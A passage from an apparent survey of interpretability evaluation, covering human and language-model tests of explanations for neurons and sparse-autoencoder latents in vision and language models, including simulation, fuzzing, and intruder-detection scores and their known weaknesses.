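The best predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its latents' responses were. The researchers measured concentration from the heatmaps with an index that runs from 0 for a uniform response to 1 for a response at a single pixel. Across the six networks, the index correlated with localizability at 0.91 and with fit at 0.99. A small hot spot gives people something definite to point at or name. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which may be why people located its latents better than DINOv2's.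 However, there were only six networks, and they differ in many other ways.

### Confidence and accuracy

People were most confident about DINOv2, which ranked last on localizability and agreement and second to last on fit. Across networks, average confidence correlated with fit at only 0.34 and with agreement at 0.30. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is, and note that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a prime example of interpretable features.

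The correlations alone are weak evidence for this, because they cover only six networks and participants' average confidence differed by 0.3 points between them on a five-point scale. The result also concerns averages over whole networks. In 2023, when the references were photographs, participants' more confident answers were more often correct within almost every network. People may therefore be able to tell which of a network's units they understand, but still misjudge whether that network is easier to understand than another.

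Participants in 2023 also got feedback after every trial, so they could adjust their confidence. People who write descriptions usually get no such feedback, and neither do people who read an explanation of a language model and find it clear.

### Heatmaps and CLIP as judges

Both tasks rely on a substitute for the ground truth. In the click task, the substitute is the RISE heatmap, which only estimates where the latent responds. To check this estimate, Colin and colleagues also scored the clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC.

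| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| HSIC | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |

The paper says the broad order of the networks is preserved, which somewhat overstates the agreement. ViT-B stays first under HSIC, but its lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S drops from second to fourth. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.71, which is not significant with six networks (p = 0.11). The lower scores under HSIC are partly to be expected, because participants had learned about each latent from RISE heatmaps. DINOv2 and SigLIP score poorly with both methods, so their low scores are more trustworthy than the gap between ViT-B and the best foundation models.

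For descriptions, the substitute is CLIP, and the version used as the judge is also one of the six networks being evaluated. The researchers scored the descriptions again with six other image-text models. Both supervised networks stayed ahead of all four foundation models every time, and SigLIP was always last, even when a SigLIP model was the judge. The order in between was less stable. With BLIP as the judge, CLIP fell from third place to fifth, well behind both DINO networks. The supervised networks' lead on this measure therefore doesn't depend on the choice of judge, but all the judges are limited to comparing a sentence with pictures, without using the network that the sentence is about.

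The latents also vary between training runs. When the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder for each network from a different random start, only about half of the latents for CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in the new one, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Leaving out the unmatched latents changed each network's localizability by at most 3.3 points, so the comparison between networks depends little on them. But an explanation of a single latent may describe something that another training run would not have produced.

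### Naming a latent and predicting it

In a small user study from September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*) showed participants five bird photographs, each divided into 16 squares. A number from 0 to 2 in each square showed how strongly the latent responded there. Participants wrote down what they thought the latent detects, then predicted the numbers for ten new photographs, five that activate the latent strongly and five chosen at random.

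The experiment used only two latents, one for tree branches and one for water, and most people named both correctly. Their predictions were much less accurate. The average correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and it varied widely between people. These averages may be too high, because the researchers had removed participants who gave vague or missing descriptions for both latents, leaving 16 of 21.

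A study of 16 people and two easily named latents can't show how common this gap is. But it avoids the main weakness of the fit score, because the correct answers come from the network's own activations on images that participants had not seen. Participants' descriptions suggest that naming was not enough because "water" is a correct name for one latent, but a reader can't predict from the name which patch of water will activate it more. One participant wrote that this latent responds more strongly to more pronounced waves. Another saw that it had to do with colour and texture but could not tell what separated medium from high activation.

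## 2023 to 2026: language models as judges of written explanations

People can test a description of a unit by using it to predict the unit's activations, but only for a small number of units. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, and sparse autoencoders for newer models can have millions of latents. So since 2023, one language model has usually written the descriptions and another has made the predictions. The first model writes each description from texts that activate the unit, so these descriptions are quite different from the explanations that models give of their own answers.

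### Explain, then simulate

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this idea to every neuron in GPT-2 XL, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages that activate the neuron strongly, with the activation at each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some new passages, and predicts the activation at each token. In this role it is the simulator.
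3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's real activations.

Before the first step, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes, the program sets negative activations to zero and rescales the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s, taken over all tokens of all passages:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

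It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose a neuron responds to exclamation marks and the scoring set contains only "Thank you!" and "The bridge is closed!":

| | Thank | you | ! | The | bridge | is | closed | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Simulated from "exclamation marks" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
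| Simulated from "expressions of gratitude" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true explanation scores 0.99 and the false one 0.21. But if the second passage had ended with a full stop, the neuron would not have responded to it, and the false explanation would have scored 0.49 just for picking out the right passage. The score depends heavily on which passages are in the set.

Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random passages might not activate them at all. Bills and colleagues therefore also used "top-and-random" sets, in which half the passages are among those that activate the neuron most and half are random.

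A high correlation doesn't show that the simulated activations could do the neuron's job in the network. To measure that, Bills and colleagues also defined an ablation score:

1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is how much the network's next-token predictions change when the simulated activations replace the real ones. D(mean) is how much they change when the neuron's average activation replaces the real ones. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call this the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

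Most of GPT-4's explanations scored badly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives an average score of about 0.15, and scores were lower in later layers. Explanations for over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI's short summary of the paper, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, describes most of those neurons as "not very interesting".

The neurons themselves were part of the problem, because a polysemantic neuron may have no accurate short description. To find directions that are easier to explain, Bills and colleagues also repeatedly explained a direction and then adjusted it to raise its score. In one layer, these directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. The comparison favors the directions because they were optimized for high scores, but it shows that the method can produce high scores for some units.

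Human contractors in the study also wrote explanations, which scored better than GPT-4's but still poorly. Contractors also compared explanations and preferred those with higher scores. Atkinson and Feucht explain that this comparison was meant to rule out explanations that help GPT-4 make predictions in a way no person could follow. Human evaluation also indicated that GPT-4 was still a worse simulator than people.

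The contractors' preferences show that high-scoring explanations are plausible to people as well as useful to GPT-4, but not how accurately a person could predict the neuron's activations from them.

### All and only the inputs described

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 explanations chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8 and so should have been the best. They treated each explanation as a claim that its neuron responds to all inputs of a certain kind and to nothing else.

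To test "all", they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. The neuron should be active on every one. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid and removed the rest. To test "nothing else", they searched a large collection of text for words that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each word fits the explanation.

On average, 64% of the words that fit an explanation activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the words that activated the neuron fit its explanation (recall). For example, one neuron that supposedly responds to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

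GPT-4's explanations had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.56. Randomly chosen explanations had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's were informative, but they were wrong far too often to rely on. GPT-4's scores did not predict which of these 300 explanations were more accurate (their correlation with F1 was −0.1), but all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

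Huang and colleagues explain how a faulty explanation can get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring set has the five passages that activate the neuron most, all containing "2000", and five random passages. The mistake lowers the score only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

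Their test counts any activation above zero as a response, which is strict in one respect, because GPT-4 wrote the explanations from strong activations. A higher cut-off could improve recall, since some of the words that the explanations missed may activate the neurons only weakly. It could not improve precision, because even fewer of the described words would then count as activating the neuron.

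Some errors also depend on how one reads the explanation. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the explanations that Bills and colleagues published contain the phrase "related to", which can cover almost anything.

### Changing the neuron

A neuron can respond to years even if the network doesn't use it to work with them. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they changed activations and observed the network's output.

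They used tasks that GPT-2 XL always solves, such as completing "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They also ran the network on "The year after 2000 is", copied a neuron's activation from that run and inserted it into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the rest of the network gets the year from this neuron, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The score is the share of prompt pairs in which the output changes as the explanation implies.

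The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capitals. They involved concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which appear in about 80,000 of the explanations. The researchers ranked the neurons in three ways: by the scores of GPT-4's explanations, by how closely each neuron's activation followed the concept in the test inputs, and at random. For each ranking, they changed groups of neurons together, from the top 1% to all of them.

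In most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had no more effect than random ones, with explanations about numbers the only exception. Neurons chosen by their activations had far more effect than either group. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that the explanations cover only which inputs activate a neuron, so an explanation could be right even if the neuron has no influence on the task. Several neurons may also carry the same information, in which case changing one of them would do little. But the ranking by activations shows that the layers did contain groups of neurons with strong effects, and GPT-4's explanations did not help to find them. For editing a model, choosing the neurons labelled "verbs" would have worked about as well as choosing neurons at random.

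### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, since the simulator has to produce a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced the numbers with yes-or-no questions. They reasoned that because a sparse autoencoder's latent is zero for nearly every token, a good explanation should mainly let a reader judge whether the latent is active.

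Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from 40 passages of 32 tokens, and a model then scored the explanation in two main ways. In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five passages and decides which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the tokens that the explanation describes. If the explanation is "positions in American football, specifically the tight end", the scorer should accept a sentence about a player with "tight end" marked and reject a sentence about coaches with "about" and "men" marked.

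With Llama as the scorer, scoring explanations for 100,000 latents cost an estimated $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 with the cheapest method and $18,700 if the model had to predict token by token. The median explanation scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, where guessing gives 0.5. Random explanations scored 0.51 on both, so the scores evidently depended on the content of the explanations.

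The two tasks reveal different mistakes. Llama explained one latent as responding to verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. This explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it describes the right kind of token, but only 0.43 on detection because such verbs occur in many kinds of passages. Both tasks have yes/no answers, so accuracy also depends on the scorer's criterion.

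The accuracy of an explanation also depended on which passages the explainer was given. Given only the strongest activations of one latent, Llama described "the concept of a buffer". Given activations of all strengths, it also mentioned words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Explanations written from the top passages were generally less accurate for weaker activations, much as extreme photographs had been a poor guide to ordinary ones in the vision experiments. But a wider sample sometimes made the explanation worse. For a latent that responds to food, often leftovers, the explanation became a vague description of grammar, and the detection score fell from 0.89 to 0.54.

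To compare the scores with human judgment, Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 explanations against 700 passages in total, on a scale from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). The rank correlation with the average human rating was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two scores that take even less compute reached only 0.34 and 0.32.

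These correlations are fairly high, but the raters were grading how well an explanation fits a passage and did not have to predict anything. An explanation that is much too broad can still get top marks, because it fits every passage in which the latent is active. The result therefore supports using fuzzing as an inexpensive substitute for people's ratings, but not for participants in a prediction task.

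Paulo and colleagues also scored explanations of what a latent does to the model's output. One latent made the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple description. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure, so a low fuzzing score can mean that the explanation describes the latent's inputs when the simple pattern is in its effect on the output.

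### Explanations that are too broad

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 methods of scoring explanations of neurons in image and language models. They started with the best explanation of each neuron and a list of the inputs that fit it, then changed the list in one of two ways. In the missing-labels test, they randomly removed half of the inputs, as if the explanation were too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added random inputs until the list was twice as long, as if the explanation were too broad. A method passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

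Only five methods passed, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed on top-and-random sets, which Bills and colleagues had used to calculate it. On those sets, doubling the list lowered the score for only 60% of real neurons, compared with over 99% on a uniform random sample of inputs. Balanced accuracy and AUC, the usual measures for detection and fuzzing, also failed to penalize overly broad explanations.

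This is because most units are rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 1,000, and its explanation fits that passage and one other. A scorer who follows the explanation recognises the active passage and is wrong about one of the 999 inactive ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive passages, is then 0.9995. Yet half of the passages the explanation describes do not activate the latent, and F1 is only 0.67.

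Forced choice has the same weakness when the weaker query is chosen at random. Oikarinen and colleagues group the 2023 vision experiment with AUC, the probability that a random active input ranks above a random inactive one. If participants had to choose between an active passage and a random inactive one, this overly broad explanation would almost never mislead them.

A better test would use inactive passages that resemble the active ones. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate latents with similar directions, and cite earlier work in which many explanations did not distinguish between such latents. Oikarinen and colleagues warn of the opposite problem when texts are generated from the explanation. These texts can't reveal what else activates the unit, so the test favours explanations that are too narrow.

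### High scores for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models, with their trained weights and with randomized weights. The randomized models have learned nothing, so their latents might be expected to be hard to explain. The researchers had Llama explain 100 latents from each autoencoder and score the explanations by fuzzing.

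For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the trained and random versions had similar scores. The difference was clearer in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers replaced the input for each token with fresh random noise, so that the same word gave the network a different input each time. Fuzzing scores then fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because they represent a word such as "river" similarly each time it occurs, so a sparse autoencoder can find a latent for that word. The latents of random networks did tend to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the latents' activations were spread over more tokens in later layers, which is consistent with more abstract features, but the fuzzing score did not reflect this difference.

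The experiment shows that a high score is poor evidence that the network has learned something. A high-scoring explanation may still be faithful, as "responds to the word river" may be for such a latent. The automatic score for image networks had the same limitation, since it was already well above 0.5 before training.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related test that randomizes part of the sparse autoencoder instead of the network. Versions with random feature directions scored close to fully trained ones. In a separate test of how well five latents together identify a concept, versions with frozen random parts scored only 3–8% lower than fully trained ones. Some training seems necessary, since Paulo and colleagues found that a completely untrained sparse autoencoder scored only 0.55 on fuzzing.

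### Scores that change with the sample

If a score measures a property of a latent, it should stay about the same when researchers repeat the procedure with a different random sample of passages. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on about 250 latents from each of two language models. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

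ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The ICC is 0.5 when scores vary as much between latents as they do between repetitions for the same latent. The table shows the ICC for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
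| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

With a new sample, a latent's simulation score was no closer to its old score than to another latent's. (An estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero by chance.) The ten highest-scoring latents in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random lists would. A paraphrase should make little difference to a score. Simulation and detection scores were stable when only the wording changed, but fuzzing scores were not.

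For every score and both models, the choices about passages, explainer and wording together mattered more than the type of sparse autoencoder. In simulation scores for Pythia, for example, the sample accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

This comparison is only weak evidence against the scores, because the types compared may be about equally interpretable. Random variation in the scores of single latents also largely averages out over hundreds of them, and average scores were much more stable. The unreliable ranking of single latents is the more serious finding, because researchers often use scores to choose which latents to study. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several samples and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5.

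### Scoring without reading the explanation

Repeating an evaluation can't reveal a flaw that is present every time. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such flaws in how programs construct the test items. The main example comes from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of latents with stored fuzzing results.

A typical stored run has 20 passages that activate the latent and five that don't. In the active passages, the program marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. The inactive passages have no such tokens, so it marks some at random. The number it marks is the average number of tokens with any activation per active passage, rounded up.

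The two procedures mark different numbers of tokens. If only two of an active passage's four active tokens reach the 30% threshold, the passage gets two marks, while the inactive passages get about four. Across 1,001 runs on 500 random latents of GPT-2 small, the active passages averaged 1.9 marks and the inactive ones 3.6.

Chen's rule is to answer "yes" whenever the number of marks in a passage differs from the number given to inactive passages, regardless of the explanation or the words in the passage. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models whose answers Neuronpedia had stored. On 27 runs with latents from another model, Gemma 2, the rule scored 0.981 and the language models scored 0.794.

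The rule had an unfair advantage because it used the number of marks in the inactive passages, which Chen supplied. A second rule inferred this number from the unlabelled passages in each run, and answered "yes" for any passage with fewer marks than the highest count in that run. In a preregistered test on 500 new GPT-2 latents, the second rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. The result for Gemma was inconclusive. Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 runs, which makes a serious error unlikely.

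The position of the marked token is another such clue. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 passages are usually centred on the strongest activation, so answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.979 on the reconstructed items. The current version of Paulo and colleagues' software no longer centres passages by default, but it always marks the token at the same position in inactive passages. A rule based only on this position scored 0.978.

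Chen also examined 400 neurons from the data that Bills and colleagues published. GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Predicting 1 for every token in the five top passages and 0 everywhere else gives 0.227. This baseline relies on the published files listing the top passages first, an order GPT-4 did not see. Still, the comparison shows how much correlation can come from separating the top passages from the random ones, without identifying which token matters. Chen recommends reporting the correlation within passages separately.

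### A test for evidence about the explanation

These rules do for text what the trials with uninformative photographs did for images: they measure the score that is possible without the explanation. Chen proposes to count a score as evidence about an explanation only if it meets two conditions:

score with the real explanation > S

score with a shuffled explanation ≤ S

S is the score that the best rule from a set fixed in advance gets on the same items without using the explanation. A shuffled explanation is one that belongs to a different unit.

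The conditions concern what can be concluded from a score, and a scorer can fail them without having used a shortcut. Chen replaced the marks in the inactive passages with sets of marks from the active ones, so that counting no longer helped. The count rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models behind the stored results, changed by only 0.001, so it had apparently not been counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, another of those models, may have used the position of the marks, since it was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an active passage if the middle token was unmarked.

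The test also works poorly when the clues are strong. If S is 0.969, a scorer that gets 0.975 with the real explanation and 0.965 with a shuffled one meets both conditions, although the two scores differ by only 0.01. Removing the clues first and reporting the gap between scores with real and shuffled explanations would each make the test much more informative.

Chen did this for simulation, cutting passages at random positions so that the strongest activation could be anywhere. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between predefined answers. Over 49 latents, its predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.331 when it was given the real explanation and 0.013 when it was given a shuffled one. Guessing from position alone scored close to zero. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real explanation and 0.019 with a shuffled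 one. Language models can therefore use written explanations to predict activations, although many stored scores aren't proof that they did.

Chen does not claim that published rankings of latents or sparse autoencoders are wrong. A clue that raises every score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. When Chen removed the marks' clues from one published comparison, between a larger and a smaller sparse autoencoder for Gemma, the gap changed by only 0.004, compared with a published difference of 0.03. A preregistered test on the 49 latents did not show that clues about position had changed their ranking either. But the test was not very sensitive. When Chen planted such a clue in half of a set of 43 latents, the test missed it in all 200 attempts.

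## 2023 to 2026: people tested on features of language models

Written explanations are meant for people, but few researchers have tested whether people can use them to predict how a language model's latents respond. In most studies that involved people, participants gave ratings instead.

### Ratings

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, wanted to know whether the latents they had found in a small language model were easier to interpret than its neurons. They trusted no metric more than human judgment, so one of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a random sample without knowing which units were latents. He formed an interpretation of each unit and then gave points for:

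- his confidence in the interpretation (0–3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0–5)
- how well it fits the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next (0–3)
- whether any of those next tokens that don't fit are clearly less affected than those that do (0–1)
- how specific the interpretation is (0–3)

The maximum is 14, because the single extra point is available only when some of the next tokens don't fit.

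A polysemantic neuron can seem to respond to one thing if the rater sees only its strongest activations. Jermyn therefore divided the whole range of activations into 11 equal intervals, looked at passages from across the range, and scored each interval separately. He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. Intervals with stronger activations fit his interpretations better than weaker ones.

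Such a large difference, found by a rater who didn't know which units were which, is good evidence that people find patterns more readily in latents than in neurons. It is weaker evidence that the patterns were right. Jermyn graded each interpretation against the same passages he had used to form it, so he never had to predict anything. A false interpretation that fit all those passages would get full marks. Sampling weaker activations makes this less likely. For example, a rater who thought the exclamation-mark unit detects gratitude would drop that idea after seeing that "The bridge is closed!" also activates it, though less strongly.

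Jermyn's ratings also showed a difference that an automatic score missed. Bricken and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. The automatic score measured how well a language model predicted activations from written explanations, and its median was higher for the shuffled copy's latents. Jermyn rated the trained model's latents higher, partly because his rubric gives points for sensible effects on the next token, which a network with shuffled weights can't have.

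Later studies used more raters and simpler scales. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether a latent was interpretable. Five raters judged 150 latents from one model, and seven judged 192 from another. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) used the same three answers to compare three types of sparse autoencoder and found them about equally interpretable, though a three-point scale could easily miss a small difference.

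Two other studies describe mistakes that raters make. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the raters were two of the paper's authors, who expected that they had sometimes been overconfident about polysemantic latents and sometimes missed abstract patterns. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), machine learning researchers rated units from 0 to 100. They gave random latents an average of 52.8, significantly more than neurons. However, they often named a topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammar, such as "plural nouns".

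Agreement between raters doesn't solve this problem. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently rated how plausible the interpretations of 40 latents were. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865 and were within one point of each other for 92.5% of the latents. This shows that they judged plausibility similarly, but they would also agree if a false interpretation had convinced them both.

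### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Topic model researchers had faced the same choice between asking people for ratings and giving them a task with a right answer. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes both approaches. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, and researchers usually present it as a list of its most probable words.

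Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues introduced the task, called word intrusion, in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). Participants on Mechanical Turk saw a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order, and had to pick the intruder. The intruder had a low probability in that topic but a high one in another, so people couldn't pick it out just because it was rare. In the set dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, the intruder is obviously apple. If a topic's words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and will be right about one time in six.

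An answer is correct only if it matches the model's grouping, even when that grouping is strange. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and 87.5% of participants picked "taxis" as the intruder. Because the model had put "taxis" in the topic, their answers counted against the topic. Chang and colleagues compared three types of topic model. The type that was generally best at predicting new documents did worst in the tests with people, so accurate prediction did not guarantee topics that people could recognise.

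Researchers then used the task on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Each position in the list works much like a topic, and its top words are those with the highest numbers there. Three judges did the task for *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), and *SPINE* (2017) tested 300 positions per embedding on Mechanical Turk. Researchers still use the task on topic models. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) collected 2,335 answers to 467 word-intrusion and related tasks.

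### From words to passages

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the task to latents of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They replaced single words with passages of 32 tokens, because many latents activate on several tokens in a passage. Each trial has four passages that activate the latent and one intruder that doesn't. The activating tokens are highlighted, as are a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.

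For example, a trial for a latent that responds to borrowing and lending might look like this, with the passages shortened and the highlighted words in bold:

1. She **lent** him the car for the weekend.
2. The bank approved the **loan** in March.
3. The ferry leaves **at** noon from the north pier.
4. He **borrowed** a ladder from next door.
5. Many students were still in **debt** at thirty.

The participant should pick the third passage. Guessing at random would be correct 20% of the time. The four activating passages all come from one randomly chosen tenth of the latent's activations, and the participant doesn't know which one.

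People were right 65% of the time on average across 56 latents, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. It was up to 20% higher for the strongest activations than for the weakest, but was well above chance even for the weakest. On the most interpretable latents, people were right more than 75% of the time even at weak activations.

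Accuracy had also declined for image units, but in those experiments the reference images always had extreme activations. In the intruder task, participants compare passages that activate the feature equally strongly, so the decline here can't come from generalising from strong examples to weak ones. It suggests that weakly activating passages have less in common, or that what they share is harder to see.

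Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, did the same task, and its scores for the 56 latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. People mostly did better than Claude. Paulo and Belrose found this reassuring because it suggests that language models don't succeed by using patterns that people can't see.

### Who the participants were

The human participants were Paulo and Belrose themselves. They knew how the trials worked, including that the intruder's highlights were random, and they had studied many latents before. Their scores show what well-informed, motivated people can do, but not how a newcomer would do. In a smaller test with 40 latents, the scores of two human labellers correlated at 0.87, but each labeller did only three to five trials per latent.

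Participants also saw each latent about 10 to 20 times in the main test. The order was mixed so that the same latent rarely came up twice in a row, but participants could still remember it from earlier trials. Claude had no memory of earlier trials, so memory could explain part of the human advantage. In the 2023 vision experiment, no participant saw the same unit twice. With so few trials per latent, the scores for individual latents are also imprecise. For 15 trials and a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points.

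The highlights may have made the task easier. In the example, a participant could pick the ferry passage just because "at" is an odd word to highlight, without noticing that the others are about borrowing. When a latent activates on several neighbouring tokens, random highlights may also look unusually scattered. Participants could therefore score above 20% without finding what the other four passages have in common. Paulo and Belrose didn't measure this baseline, although they could have with trials in which the four correctly highlighted passages come from four different latents.

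In a variation of the task, all five passages activated the latent, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. Paulo and Belrose gave this task to Llama 3.1 70B, but not to people. Llama was right 51% of the time when one of the weakest passages was hidden among the strongest. When the other four passages were weak, it never did better than chance, and it found a strong intruder among them only about 13% of the time, perhaps because the strongest passage looked the most typical. So if someone can tell active passages from inactive ones, that is poor evidence that they can predict how strongly a passage activates the latent.

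### A similarity score for text

Paulo and Belrose also tried to replace participants with a similarity measure, much as the Machine Interpretability Score does for images. They made a similar comparison, but instead of DreamSim they used an embedding model with 22 million parameters, which turns each passage into a list of numbers.

This score takes little compute, but its correlation with the human intruder scores was only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude's scores. Noise in the human scores can't explain the difference, because both correlations use the same human data.

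Paulo and Belrose blame the embedding model's small size and its failure to focus on the activating tokens. Suppose a latent responds to the word "but". Its passages may be about cooking, tax law and football, so they are no more alike in overall meaning than random passages. A person who sees "but" highlighted each time finds the pattern at once. The embedding model probably doesn't treat the highlighting marks as a sign of which words matter. DreamSim also had the advantage of being tuned to people's judgments.

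### Understanding without a sentence

Paulo and Belrose deliberately left out written explanations. When a language model predicts a latent's activations badly from a description, this may be because the latent is hard to understand or because the description is poor. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of existing scores in *DECODE*. Intruder detection helps to separate the two causes. If people find the intruder nearly every time but the description scores badly, the description is probably poor.

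Paulo and Belrose also question whether an interpretable latent must have a meaning that fits in a few words. They call a latent interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell passages that activate it from passages that don't. This is plausible, because people can recognise a friend's voice without being able to describe it. The 65% shows that participants often needed no description, but they may well have put the pattern into words as they worked, so the latents weren't necessarily hard to describe.

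This definition suits researchers who can look at the passages themselves. It is of little use to an auditor who receives a list of 10,000 latents with a one-line description of each. The auditor needs to know whether the descriptions are true and whether they are enough to predict what the latents do.

Intruder detection can't answer either question, because participants never see a description. If someone labelled the borrowing latent "names of rivers", the score would stay the same. Participants' own explanations may also go untested, since a false one such as "gratitude" can still lead them to the intruder.

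An earlier study of word embeddings, *Word Equations* (2020), did include the label in the task. Participants looked for the intruder among five words, with or without the name of the dimension as a hint. The hint made them significantly more accurate (p = 0.040), so the names carried some useful information. But participants could also see the four words that belonged together, so the result doesn't show how well they could have done from the name alone.

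Scores for descriptions also partly reflect how clear the latent is. Across the 56 latents, the human intruder scores correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.69 and with detection scores at 0.50, even though the intruder test doesn't use a description. A clear latent is presumably easier to describe well, so researchers comparing two ways of writing explanations should test both on the same latents.

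### People doing the scorer's job

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) did give people written explanations. It studied gpt-oss-20b, a language model whose layers each contain 32 subnetworks called experts. In each layer, a router sends each token to four of them. The units are the experts, and the response to predict is whether the router chooses a particular expert for a token. The explanations can be long because one expert often handles many unrelated things. One explanation lists injuries, code and technical writing, the endings of brand names, and electronic components.

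A language model normally scored these explanations in a task much like fuzzing, judging whether at least one highlighted token in a passage fit. In a blind check, people did the same job for 150 passages, six for each of 25 experts, with two people labelling each passage. Lasy and colleagues measured agreement in two ways:

| | Two people | A person and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 80.7% | 85.7% |
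| Cohen's kappa | 0.487 | 0.602 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

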